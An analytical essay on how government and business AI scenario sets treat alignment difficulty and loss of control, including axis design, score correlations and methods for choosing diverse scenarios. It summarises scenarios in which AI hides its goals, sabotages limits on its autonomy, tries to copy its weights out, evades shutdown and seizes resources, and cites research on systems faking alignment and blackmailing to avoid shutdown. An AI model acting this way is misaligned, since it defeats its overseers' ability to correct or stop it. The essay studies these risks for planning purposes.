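None of these sets has an axis for any of the three uncertainties, and alignment difficulty does not vary even within the stories. This is weak evidence about AI scenarios in general, because these sets were chosen for their focus on progress, adoption and readiness. Publishers who worry more about control will naturally choose other axes. The table is better evidence that concentration is the easiest of the three for business-minded authors to notice. Executives already know what it is like to depend on a supplier who can raise prices. In the Forum's larger survey of more than 10,000 executives, about 24 percent expected AI to increase concentration across several industries, and the same share expected it to create many new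 jobs.

The publishers have decent reasons for their choices. The Forum writes for people who run strategy at ports, banks and carmakers and have to make decisions about training and suppliers. These readers might see a scenario about deceptive superintelligence as outside their job. The Forum also planned to publish a new set every quarter in 2026, so the first two didn't need to cover everything.

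Scenario axes are supposed to be things the planner cannot control, so a port operator's inability to affect how hard alignment is doesn't justify leaving it out of the operator's scenarios. The Forum made geopolitics an axis, even though a port operator can't affect relations between the United States and China either.

A better defence is that alignment would not change the decision at hand. That holds for much of the jobs set's material on training, but leaving out alignment is a real gap in its material on autonomy. A company choosing between two training courses can ignore misalignment, just as the labour ministry could when it chose between two retraining grants. But if the company is deciding how many purchases an agent may approve without a human signature, the answer depends heavily on whether the agent can be trusted. The Forum raises this second kind of decision itself in a story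 where some businesses give agents full authority, and it counts investment in "agentic workflows" among its no-regret strategies.

### When events pass the end of an axis

A scenario set can have an axis for the right uncertainty and still miss a future that lies beyond one end of that axis. This is a particular problem for the pace of AI progress, because authors base the low end on the systems available when they write and publish months later, when AI may already have advanced past it.

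The OECD's scenarios, published in February 2026, use evidence up to October 2025. In the lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, AI in mid-2030 can finish software tasks of about 4 hours half the time. METR's estimate for February 2026, which GO-Science cites in its 2026 scenarios, was already 12 hours at about the same success rate, three times the OECD's figure for 2030. Software tasks are only one measure, and METR's estimate doesn't show that AI could handle messier jobs of the same length, but the OECD used the same kind of measure to define the scenario.

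AI has advanced even further in mathematics. AI systems in Progress Stalls can do some university-level mathematics but still struggle with novel problems. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The best AI of 2030 could now be limited to what the OECD describes only if AI got worse or governments took the best systems away.

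The OECD itself notes that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules that out. But the level of AI capability described in the plateau scenario is out of date. An education ministry that took the description literally would prepare for AI weaker than the systems its students could already use, and would probably conclude that it had more time than it does.

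The UK's capability axis, one of six in the 2026 set, starts at a higher level. GO-Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 and warns that even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, when it published the set. At the low end, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs" or keep learning after its release. Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, score 1, and in both, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce novel insights.

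The Riemann proof came only five months after publication, and it is hard to think of a clearer example of a novel insight. The word "autonomously" gives GO-Science some room, since people may still choose the problem, steer the work and check the result. GO-Science also expected AI to be strongest in fields where answers can be verified, as mathematical proofs can. AI that can prove a famous conjecture may be much less useful in a biology laboratory, where each experiment takes weeks and the results are ambiguous. So the low end of the UK axis is not plainly wrong in the way that the OECD's 4 hours is, but it needs rewriting, because a general limit on breakthroughs no longer describes mathematics, and officials who use Slow Burn as their cautious case may underestimate how much research AI can already do.

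The World Economic Forum's jobs scenarios avoid this problem by not tying the ends of the AI progress axis to any level of capability. Progress is either "incremental" or "exponential", and no single result can make either label out of date, but readers can't easily tell which half of the matrix matches actual progress. The only measure of AI capability in the set's tables is the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of college-level questions that combine text and images. The baseline is 84.2 out of 100, so even exponential progress could add only 15.8 points, and incremental progress might add most of those too.

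How far the axis extends at the high end matters at least as much for loss of control. In the Forum's Supercharged Progress, AI breakthroughs have shortened the time to artificial general intelligence, which is still only a "looming" risk in 2030. The Age of Displacement, the Forum's other scenario with fast AI progress, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. In the OECD's top scenario, AI reaches human level on most cognitive abilities, and a variant includes superintelligence. An axis that stops where the Forum's does leaves out the systems that would be hardest for people to correct or switch off, so loss of control is bound to look like a minor risk.

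Fast progress also makes the Forum's unstated assumption about alignment riskier. Faster progress makes some scenarios less likely, including the Co-Pilot Economy, in which people check most of what AI does. If AI keeps advancing as it did in 2026, planners will rely more on Supercharged Progress and the Age of Displacement, the two scenarios that work only if alignment is fairly easy.

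## How the UK government's scenarios treat alignment and loss of control

Some official scenario exercises include alignment on an axis. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published sets of AI scenarios in 2023 and 2026, and both vary how well AI systems do what people intend and how well people can control them. Each set also includes a story about a system that may be deceiving the people who run it.

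GO-Science had more reason than most publishers to include alignment and loss of control. It wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, to inform the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. For the second, it worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Its outside reviewers and advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and researchers from two centres that study extreme risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The World Economic Forum, by contrast, thanked nobody from a leading AI developer in either of its sets.

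### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The government published its 2023 set of scenarios in April 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed to it through workshops and reviews. The team began with 27 narrow uncertainties, such as the level of investment in AI, public sentiment and the supply of computing power. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.

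For each of the five, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 and used them as the ends of an axis. GO-Science called this "an unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

The five axes, each with two ends, gave 32 combinations. The team compared all 40 pairings of ends from different axes and struck out the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the ones they found most diverse and interesting, and the top five became scenarios. The vote therefore dropped eight combinations that had passed the team's check.

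The team deliberately left a largely favourable scenario out of the 2023 set, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the policy-off scenarios excluded. As a result, even "AI Disrupts the Workforce", the scenario with the safest AI, is about unemployment and protests.

In 2026 the office kept the method and most of the axes, but it separated AI's effect on jobs from AI adoption, which brought the number of axes to six. It rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth, partly to show that AI could become much safer. The other four are updates of scenarios from 2023, so that year's vote still strongly influences which futures British officials read about.

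### From Safety to Security

The 2023 axis, called Safety, already combined several conditions. At the safer end, developers' safety measures keep up with the technology, people can interpret how models work, and the models follow widely accepted social values. People also let AI into critical systems only where they trust the safety measures. The axis had no clear place for a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly but reflects values most of the public rejects, or for a model that nobody can control but that nobody has connected to anything important.

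This breadth was intentional. GO-Science described AI safety as a "socio-technical challenge" that technical measures alone could not solve, and listed five meanings that experts gave the term, from technical evaluation to the fair treatment of different groups. In a companion paper, the UK government likewise cautioned that the paper's technical emphasis was not meant to overstate what technology could do.

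In 2023, GO-Science put malicious use of AI under the axis for level and distribution of use rather than under Safety, but it didn't keep the two separate when it wrote the scenarios. In AI "Wild West", the big AI companies have built fairly effective safety systems, and the main problems come from criminals and hostile states who clone voices and faces for fraud and espionage. GO-Science still gave this scenario only 2 out of 5 for Safety.

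GO-Science moved malicious use into the 2026 axis and renamed the axis Security. It now explicitly combines alignment, control, interpretability and malicious use. At the low end, AI systems "often act unintendedly, evade human control", and malfunctions and malicious use are "severe and widespread". At the high end, systems "act as intended, remain within human control", and malfunctions and malicious use are rarer and less serious. Some malicious use remains even at the high end, because GO-Science considers complete prevention impossible.

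On the new axis, "alignment" means that AI systems reliably act as their operators intend, and it no longer includes questions about bias and whose values to follow. The amount of autonomy that people give AI now belongs mainly to the adoption axis. Both changes make it easier to learn about the technology itself from a score, but adding malicious use makes it harder again.

GO-Science explains the new name only by saying that it changed several titles after feedback from peer reviewers, to reflect more clearly what the axes cover. "Security" is a more natural word for protection against hackers than for protection against a system that pursues its own goals. The government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so the new title fits its vocabulary, but GO-Science doesn't mention this as a reason.

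In the same revision, the office fixed another compound axis by separating labour displacement from adoption, to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs". That reasoning applies at least as well to Security, because whether a system obeys its user and whether the user is a criminal are at least as distinct as AI adoption and job losses.

### Obedient tools and disobedient systems

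A future can do well on one part of the Security axis and badly on another. In one possible future, AI systems do exactly what anyone asks, and criminal gangs use them to break into banks. In another, the safeguards stop nearly all criminals, but the systems have picked up goals their developers never intended and resist correction. GO-Science describes only the two ends of the scale in detail, and either future could reasonably score 2.

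The two futures require different policies. If the tools are obedient and the users are the problem, the government might check customers' identities, restrict the release of the most dangerous models, and put AI agents inside hospital networks to find weaknesses before attackers do. If the systems are disobedient, that last measure could be the worst choice, because it would give an untrustworthy system deep access to the networks that most need protection. The government would do better to limit how much AI can do without a person's approval, test models for deception, and delay the use of those that fail. An official who tests a plan for AI defenders in hospitals against "a world with a Security score of 2" therefore needs to know whether the score reflects misuse by people or disobedient systems.

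The written stories supply much of what the scores leave out.

| Scenario (2026) | Do AI systems obey? | Malicious use | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Mostly, though agents sometimes delete emails or documents | Common, but defences generally keep pace | Held back by investment cuts |
| Open Frontier | Mostly, but operators occasionally lose control | Frequent and serious; attackers generally outpace defenders | Held back by investment cuts, though outsiders can examine open models |
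| Augmented Growth | Generally | Persists, but defences stop most large-scale threats | Major progress after dangerous incidents |
| Transformation Economy | Generally | Serious incidents persist | Major progress through technical research |
| Take-Off | No; the leading system conceals its goals | Leading systems resist misuse, but terrorists with the underlying technology could do severe harm | Set aside during an arms race |

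Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for Security, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Slow Burn, AI agents still surprise their operators, but people rarely give them enough autonomy to do much damage. In Transformation Economy, people give AI agents a lot of autonomy and the agents are generally trustworthy enough for it, but criminals and hostile states keep causing serious incidents. A policy of giving agents more autonomy should look much better in Transformation Economy than in Slow Burn.

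Take-Off has the lowest possible score, and its main danger is the AI system itself, although its leading systems are robust to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

Officials who read the full Security passage for each scenario are unlikely to confuse these cases. Confusion is more likely among people who work from the summary charts, which show one Security score per scenario, or who want to track which scenario is developing. According to Global Government Forum, departments should ask what they would need to measure to know they were moving towards one of the scenarios. For Security, they would need at least two measures, because a single score might not change for years if defences against hackers improved while AI agents became harder to control.

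Some policies would improve one part of the axis and worsen another. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the clearest case in the set. Criminals can remove their safeguards, and the authorities can't easily monitor who runs them, but independent researchers can study them closely. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, openness has helped researchers make systems act as intended but has also helped attackers. A minister deciding whether to restrict open models would learn little from the combined score, because a ban might reduce misuse while making alignment research harder.

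### The case for a single axis

GO-Science does not defend the grouping at length, but there is a decent case for it. Readers already have six scores to keep in mind, and if each axis has two ends, a seventh would double the number of combinations from 64 to 128. Axes are also supposed to be independent, and alignment and misuse share some causes. For example, a company that neglects safety research will probably build systems that are easier to abuse and harder to control.

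Malicious use and loss of control can overlap. If an attacker hijacks a company's purchasing agent and has it order goods for a stranger, the company has lost control of the agent, and the police would treat the same event as fraud. In the Open Frontier scenario, operators lose control of systems through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another. Only sabotage necessarily involves a malicious person.

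In an emergency, the cause may not matter at first. A hospital that loses its appointment system needs paper records and extra staff whether a criminal gang or a misbehaving agent was responsible. Investigators may take weeks to find out which it was, so a contingency plan should not depend on knowing. Some longer-term measures also help with both problems, such as monitoring agents and making sure that people can shut them down.

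These arguments are strong for a department that mostly has to deal with AI that others have built, but much weaker for officials who decide what developers may release, how much autonomy an agent may have, or what safety research to fund, because those decisions depend on where the danger comes from. The argument about the number of axes is also weaker than it looks, because GO-Science accepted a sixth axis to separate jobs from adoption, although those two are related too.

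### Loss of control in the stories

Take-Off treats loss of control more fully than any other scenario in either set. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most advanced one acquired goals during training that lead it to resist human control, and its operators don't know this. The United States is in an arms race with China, so people dismiss warnings and put the system in charge of critical infrastructure. It then secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it has tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server. Looking ahead to 2040, GO-Science writes that such a system could harm people to keep or gain power, and in the most extreme case threaten human existence.

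The 2023 version, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, was more ambiguous. In it, a big company has launched a system that seems to be artificial general intelligence. The system has passed all the agreed checks, but the evaluators can't tell whether it is well behaved or has worked out that they are testing it. Some researchers fear that it could get around its guardrails and start improving itself. GO-Science gave this scenario 4 out of 5 for Safety. In 2026 it lowered the updated story's score to 1, to reflect the scenario's main themes more accurately and bring in themes from another story.

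The new score is clearer, and a 4 was hard to defend for a system that might have been deceiving everyone. But the older story was a more realistic test for officials in one way, because they had to decide what to do without knowing whether the system was deceiving them. Readers of Take-Off know that the system is misaligned, but the people in the story mostly don't, and to them incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work. Officials in that world might well give it a high score on the Security chart. A department that uses the scenarios to look for early warnings should expect Take-Off to resemble a much safer future for quite a long time.

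In Open Frontier, people sometimes lose control of less capable systems. GO-Science describes rogue systems that have coordinated large numbers of copies of themselves, gathered resources, evaded shutdown and caused service outages. These events are occasional in a scenario mostly about cheap open models, cyberattacks and Chinese influence. They still matter a great deal for planning, because they imply that people could lose control of AI before it is superhuman. AI in Open Frontier is about as capable as in Slow Burn, the mildest of the five scenarios.

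The other three 2026 stories contain little of this. In Slow Burn, agents delete emails. In Augmented Growth, the dangerous incidents are in the past and have prompted developers and governments to improve safety. In Transformation Economy, systems generally act as intended, although sudden breakthroughs after 2030 could make that harder to maintain.

The Security score for Transformation Economy doesn't capture people's slow loss of influence over decisions. They formally approve the big decisions but overrule AI "less and less", and GO-Science expects them to lose more influence even if the systems stay secure. Its evidence annex counts this gradual handover as one way people could lose control. The handover doesn't meet the definition of loss of control used here, because the systems aren't acting against anyone's intentions. But a government might dislike the result just as much, and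 GO-Science puts the warning under labour displacement and in the outlook to 2040.

The 2023 set also included Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario about a more ordinary kind of failure. Open-source agents complete long tasks on their own and do damage along the way, pirating software and hijacking other people's data and computing power because this helps them finish the job. They have no secret plan, and their users can often limit the harm. GO-Science merged this scenario into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both involve misalignment, but an agent that misuses other people's property to finish a task is a different problem from one that hides its aims for years, and users are more likely to notice it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Unpredictable Advanced AI would be more useful than Take-Off to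 officials preparing for more events of that kind.

### Difficulty and effort

The Security axis covers an outcome, whether AI systems obey, and does not separately cover how difficult alignment is. GO-Science discusses that difficulty well in its evidence annex. It writes that existing methods might prove adequate if progress continues, or that systems might simply absorb human values from their training data. It also writes that alignment may be a fundamental challenge, and that nobody yet has a method that reliably makes models do what their operators intend. These possibilities are close to the ends of a difficulty axis, but the published axis only separates systems that obey from those that don't.

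The stories don't fill this gap, because safety outcomes in them mostly depend on how much effort goes into safety. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, developers make serious progress on technical safety, and their systems generally behave. In Open Frontier, investment cuts have held back safety research, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems. In Take-Off, countries neglect safety because they are racing. Slow Burn is a partial exception, because safety research suffers there too, but the AI is weak and has little autonomy.

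None of the five scenarios shows well-funded developers working carefully on alignment for years and still failing. Take-Off hints that the problem is hard, since the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check and the fixes only seem to work, but the arms race alone is enough to explain the disaster. A reader could finish all five stories believing that alignment only requires enough effort. That may be true, but experts disagree about it, and Anthropic's pessimistic case, in which no amount of work solves the problem, would look very different from these five.

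Loss of control is therefore part of a compound axis in the 2026 set. Alignment difficulty is harder to classify. GO-Science lists alignment as one of the axis's four parts and explains there that its difficulty is uncertain, so it is reasonable to count difficulty as part of the axis too. A stricter reader could say that difficulty appears only in the evidence annex, because the ends of the axis mention alignment only as an outcome. On the more generous reading, this set is already well ahead of those from the World Economic Forum, the OECD and EY.

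### How the health department adapted the axis

GO-Science wrote the scenarios in general terms and encourages departments to adapt them to their own areas. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 set, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. GO-Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios, but the only adaptation it describes in its 2026 report is by the Department of Health and Social Care.

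The health department wanted to test its current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. It assumed high AI capability because it thought the important question for health and care was how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It therefore kept only the three scenarios with advanced AI: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future and compared the effects on the health system, the care system, patients, staff and equity. It then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing.

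It also redefined the other axes for its own purposes. Access became about whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, global cooperation became partly about whether the UK builds or buys its AI, and security became "whether governance frameworks can manage risk without constraining competitiveness".

GO-Science's original axis covered how AI systems and malicious users behave, while the redefined axis covers how well rules work, including some that the department writes. The original scenarios are policy-off, but the redefined axis brings British policy back in, so the adapted scenarios can't fairly test whether the department's governance will work.

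The new axis also combines two questions, whether the rules control the risks and whether they leave companies free to compete. At the good end, the rules do both. The bad end could be a country with weak rules and dangerous AI, or one with strict rules, safe AI and a struggling industry. A health minister would probably want to tighten the rules in the first country and loosen them in the second.

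The redefinition also makes officials less likely to consider some answers. Suppose the department is deciding whether AI agents may prescribe medicines without a doctor's approval. With the original axis, officials would have to consider a future in which the agents don't reliably do what doctors intend, and they might conclude that the agents shouldn't be used this way yet. With the new axis, they are more likely to look for an approval process that controls the risk without driving companies abroad. Such a process might not exist if nobody can make the agents reliable enough.

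The department's choice is defensible because it can't determine how hard alignment is and has to decide how to regulate and buy AI regardless. It also kept Take-Off, so its officials still have to think about a deceptive AI system in one of the three stories. The published case study is a short summary, and the fuller exercise may cover disobedient systems in more detail.

The department may have lost more by dropping the Open Frontier scenario than by redefining the axis. It left the scenario out because AI capability is lower there, but Open Frontier includes the failures that a hospital manager might find easiest to plan for: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, service outages, and agents that escape their operators' control without taking over the country. In two of the three remaining scenarios, AI generally behaves as intended. In the third, a superhuman system hides its goals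 after people have put it in charge of critical infrastructure. None of the three covers an ordinary agent that ignores a shutdown command, so a hospital that wanted to prepare for one would need another scenario.

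## What is lost when only a few combinations of axes are kept

The hospital's problem came from which stories the health department kept, so it would have happened even if the department had left GO-Science's axes unchanged. A published set of stories can have the same problem from the start. Six axes with two ends each give 64 combinations, but GO-Science wrote only five stories. If two axes are tied, meaning they always change together across those five, readers can't tell which of the two made a future better or worse. Tied axes can mislead readers even when each axis is well chosen.

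### How the UK stories score

In 2023, GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on five axes. On the access axis, a 1 means that big companies control access, and a 5 means that start-ups and open-source developers compete with them.

| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
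| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 2026 set has a sixth axis, labour displacement, on which a 5 means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
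| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The 2026 scores come from the story headings. Some scores in GO-Science's charts and one of its annexes differ from these by about a point. For example, Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its heading but a 2 in the annex. The differences are too small to reverse any of the patterns described here.

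### Every open world is unsafe

A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together. It is +1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, −1 if they move in perfect step but in opposite directions, and near 0 if they have no straight-line link.

The strongest correlation in the 2023 set is between access, with an average score of 2.6, and safety, with an average of 3.2. The correlation is based on multiplying each story's difference from the access average by its difference from the safety average.

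| 2023 scenario | Access minus 2.6 | Safety minus 3.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | +2.4 | −2.2 | −5.28 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | −1.6 | +1.8 | −2.88 |
| AI "Wild West" | +2.4 | −1.2 | −2.88 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | −1.6 | +0.8 | −1.28 |
| AI Disappoints | −1.6 | +0.8 | −1.28 |

The products add up to −13.6. The squares add up to 19.2 in the access column and 10.8 in the safety column, and the square root of 19.2 × 10.8 is 14.4. Dividing −13.6 by 14.4 gives about −0.94, so the two axes have close to a perfect negative correlation.

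Suppose a minister tests a proposed ban on releasing powerful open models against these scenarios. In both open scenarios, the ban has serious harms to address, because criminals and hostile states are using AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and in one of them terrorists are using open models to develop bioweapons. In the three closed scenarios, the ban changes little, and safety already scores 4 or 5. None of the five scenarios could therefore show the ban failing on safety.

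Two kinds of future could count against the ban. One is an open world with safe AI, where a ban would slow innovation and gain little. The other is a closed world with unsafe AI, where a ban would shut out the independent researchers who might find the faults. The 2023 set includes neither, although GO-Science describes the second danger in its chapter on the evidence. It warns that undetected biases could spread across many uses if a few closed models dominate.

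The minister would see some benefits of openness. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, academics use open tools to make rapid discoveries in healthcare and green technology, and GO-Science lists openness among the trade-offs that policymakers have to weigh. But the stories can't show how much of the danger comes from openness itself, which is the main question.

### The tie moves to cooperation

The correlation between access and security weakened from −0.94 in the 2023 set to about −0.18 in 2026. Most of the change comes from Take-Off, in which a few American companies and their government control an AI system that nobody can trust. Its predecessor, Knife's Edge, was just as closed but scored 4 for safety, even though its system might have been deceiving its evaluators. If GO-Science had given Knife's Edge a 1, the 2023 correlation would have been about −0.55, so the result depended heavily on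 how the office scored one scenario.

Important combinations can be missing even when the correlation between axes is weak. Open Frontier is the only 2026 story that scores above 3 for distribution and access, and its security score is 2, so an official who wants to know whether AI could be both open and secure has no story to consult.

Security is now correlated with global cooperation instead, at about +0.69. This correlation is weaker than the one in 2023 because Transformation Economy combines very little cooperation with fairly secure AI. No story in the set has the opposite combination, in which countries agree on and follow safety standards but the AI still disobeys. That could happen if alignment is hard and the standards require methods that don't work. An official who tests a treaty on shared standards against the 2026 stories won't see it fail for that reason.

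The 2023 set was even less informative on this point. GO-Science called stronger international collaboration a low-regret action in every scenario, yet no scenario scored above 3 for cooperation, and only AI Disappoints, which had the weakest AI, reached 3. The office inferred the benefits of cooperation from worlds that had little of it. The inference may be right, but the set includes no highly cooperative world in which to test it.

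### The missing futures in 2026

If scores of 4 and 5 count as high and 1 and 2 as low, any two axes have four possible corners. When Security is paired with each of the other five axes, exactly one corner is empty for each pair. No story combines high security with high capability or wide access, or low security with high cooperation, little adoption or few job losses. The last two gaps probably matter less, because AI that people hardly use has fewer chances to do harm.

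Another important omission is serious misalignment at middling capability. In both stories at capability 3, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. Both stories have a security score of 4 or 5, and the AI in them generally behaves as intended.

An official who thinks superhuman AI is very unlikely by 2030 might reasonably set Take-Off aside, but doing so reverses the correlation between capability and security. Across all five scenarios, the correlation is about −0.33, so more capable AI tends to be less secure. Without Take-Off, it is about +0.69. Of the four remaining scenarios, the two with human-level AI have an average security score of 4.5, while the two with weaker AI average 3.

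From this the official could easily conclude that misalignment becomes serious only when AI is superhuman, and that before then the main danger is hackers using open models. A department that believed this might let human-level agents approve payments or manage suppliers with very light checks. Open Frontier partly corrects this impression, since operators in it occasionally lose control of fairly weak systems. But it also makes the overall pattern stranger, because weak AI sometimes escapes, human-level AI behaves well, and superhuman AI deceives everyone.

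Discarding scenarios can also strengthen the correlation between two axes. The three scenarios that the health department kept have capability scores of 3, 3 and 5 and original security scores of 5, 4 and 1, which gives a correlation of about −0.97. Three points can easily produce an extreme correlation, so the figure means little. The practical problem is that the department's only scenario with badly behaved AI is also its only scenario with superhuman AI.

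None of the GO-Science scenarios combines superhuman AI that people can control with ownership by very few people. In Take-Off, a small group owns the leading systems and has what GO-Science describes as extreme power, but the AI is secretly working against the group. If the same AI obeyed its owners perfectly, they could use it to dominate everyone else, and better alignment would make them more powerful. An official who takes Take-Off seriously could miss this and conclude that alignment research would remove most of the danger.

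The 2023 set came close to including this future. Knife's Edge scored 5 for capability, 1 for access and 4 for safety, and GO-Science wrote that whoever controlled such a system would have a "huge amount of power". GO-Science lost that combination when it merged Knife's Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI to make Take-Off. The merger also removed the only scenario in which the most capable AI was open to everyone.

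### Reasons for leaving them out

The five stories are not a sample, so these correlations can't be used to estimate how openness affects safety in the real world. Six axes make 15 pairs, and with five stories, random scores would produce roughly three correlations as large as the one between security and cooperation. That correlation also falls to about +0.41 when Augmented Growth is removed. The 2023 correlation changes much less, staying between −0.93 and −0.96 whichever story is removed.

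The correlations here describe the scenarios, and an official who uses the set has only those scenarios to compare. A correlation limits that comparison in the same way whether it arose by chance or by design. It is better used as a prompt to go back to the table and look for the missing combination.

A stronger defence is that the real drivers may be correlated. If open models are harder to make safe, a set with many safe open worlds would be unrealistic. Axes are meant to be independent, but both GO-Science reports explain how theirs probably affect one another, so readers can check the correlations in the scenarios against those explanations.

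For 2023, that account supports a link between open access and less safe AI, but not between controlled access and safer AI. The experts GO-Science consulted thought open access fitted best with lower capability and less safe AI. Their best matches for controlled access were higher capability, higher use and more global cooperation, but did not include safer AI. They also thought higher capability fitted well with less safe AI. Together, these views suggest a scenario with controlled access, high capability and unsafe AI, which didn't appear in the set until 2026.

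GO-Science didn't treat these links as binding. Its AI Disappoints scenario has the lowest score for both capability and access, although the experts thought low capability fit best with open access. GO-Science departed from the expected pattern there, so it could have done the same for safety.

The 2026 gaps are even harder to justify. GO-Science expects cooperation to improve security, but adds that low security "could mobilise cooperation". Countries that signed a treaty after a disaster might spend years with high cooperation and low security before the treaty worked, if it ever did. Augmented Growth, the set's one highly cooperative story, takes place after that period.

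In both of GO-Science's stories about human-level AI, developers have made major progress on alignment by 2030, but its evidence annex seems to contradict this. The annex says that misalignment may be manageable in human-level AI and becomes critical when AI exceeds human intelligence, which helps to explain the pattern of scores. But it also says that human-level capabilities, particularly in high-risk areas such as offensive hacking, will probably arrive before robust alignment solutions. It cites research in which existing systems deceived people, pretended to be aligned and used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

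Even a real correlation between two axes wouldn't justify leaving out the exceptions. A ban on open models changes access directly and affects safety only indirectly. If models are open mostly in countries that neglect safety, openness and danger will occur together, but a ban might do nothing about the neglect. A minister needs to know what happens when one factor changes and the other causes of danger stay the same, and an exercise that ties the axes together doesn't show this.

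Finally, some combinations should be dropped because they make no sense. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, distinguishes three grounds for ruling out a pair: it is a logical contradiction, it is very implausible on the evidence, or it is unacceptable for ethical or political reasons. His example of a contradiction comes from a study of Swedish bomb shelters, where a plan can't give everyone a shelter of the same quality and also favour certain regions. Ritchey advises using only the logical and empirical grounds at first, so that people find out what is possible before they judge what is desirable.

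Human-level AI with serious misalignment passes both tests, because it involves no contradiction and GO-Science's own evidence points towards it. Controllable superhuman AI in very few hands is harder to judge, because safety work tends to lag behind capability. But a close version of it passed the consistency check in 2023, so GO-Science can't have considered it incoherent then.

The experts' vote in 2023 removed eight combinations that had already passed the coherence check, so incoherence doesn't explain the final cut either. Choosing the most interesting combinations can eliminate dull but likely ones. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' simplified Shell exercise, the analyst writes up two of four outcomes and skips the others as less insightful. One of the skipped outcomes, a united oil cartel in a peaceful region, was what Shell's surprise-free scenario projected at the time.

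A strict check can also remove too many combinations. For example, a single judgement that open access clashes with safe AI would remove every scenario that has both. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, warn that this practice can discard interesting futures. They score how well each pair of outcomes fits together and combine the scores, so one poorly matched pair doesn't necessarily rule out a whole combination.

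### Methods for choosing a varied set

Researchers have developed several alternatives to a vote. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) describes a method that starts with all the combinations found plausible in a morphological analysis and uses mathematical optimisation to find a small set that is as diverse as possible. The method treats each combination as a list of positions on the axes and selects lists that are far apart. It also allows for disagreement about what counts as diverse. The researchers built it into a software tool, which the agricultural research network CGIAR and its partners have used for scenarios about food security and environmental change.

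Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that choosing combinations by distance alone can leave out an entire position on an axis. Their method finds the smallest number of combinations that together include every position, while keeping the least consistent combination as consistent as possible. They used it to help Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization choose scenarios.

Including every position still doesn't prevent ties. Two stories, one at the low end of all six UK axes and one at the high end, would include both ends of every axis, but all the axes would be perfectly tied. A stricter rule is to include every pair of ends. For six two-ended axes this takes at least six stories, only one more than GO-Science published. Here is one way to do it:

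| Story | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| B | High | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| C | High | Low | High | High | Low | Low |
| D | High | Low | High | Low | High | High |
| E | Low | High | High | Low | High | High |
| F | Low | High | Low | High | High | Low |

Story C has the obedient, highly capable and closely held AI that the 2026 set lacks, and in Story B countries cooperate but AI is insecure. Story E is not usable, though, because it has weak AI that few people use replacing large numbers of workers. Anyone writing a real set would have to leave out some pairs like that one, but they would know which ones and why.

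*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) identifies two common faults in scenario sets. Some sets contain only stories close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme stories arbitrarily. The paper also finds that an existing group of climate storylines was less diverse than it could have been. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to search for diverse, comprehensive and plausible sets of scenarios for complex systems such as cities and energy grids.

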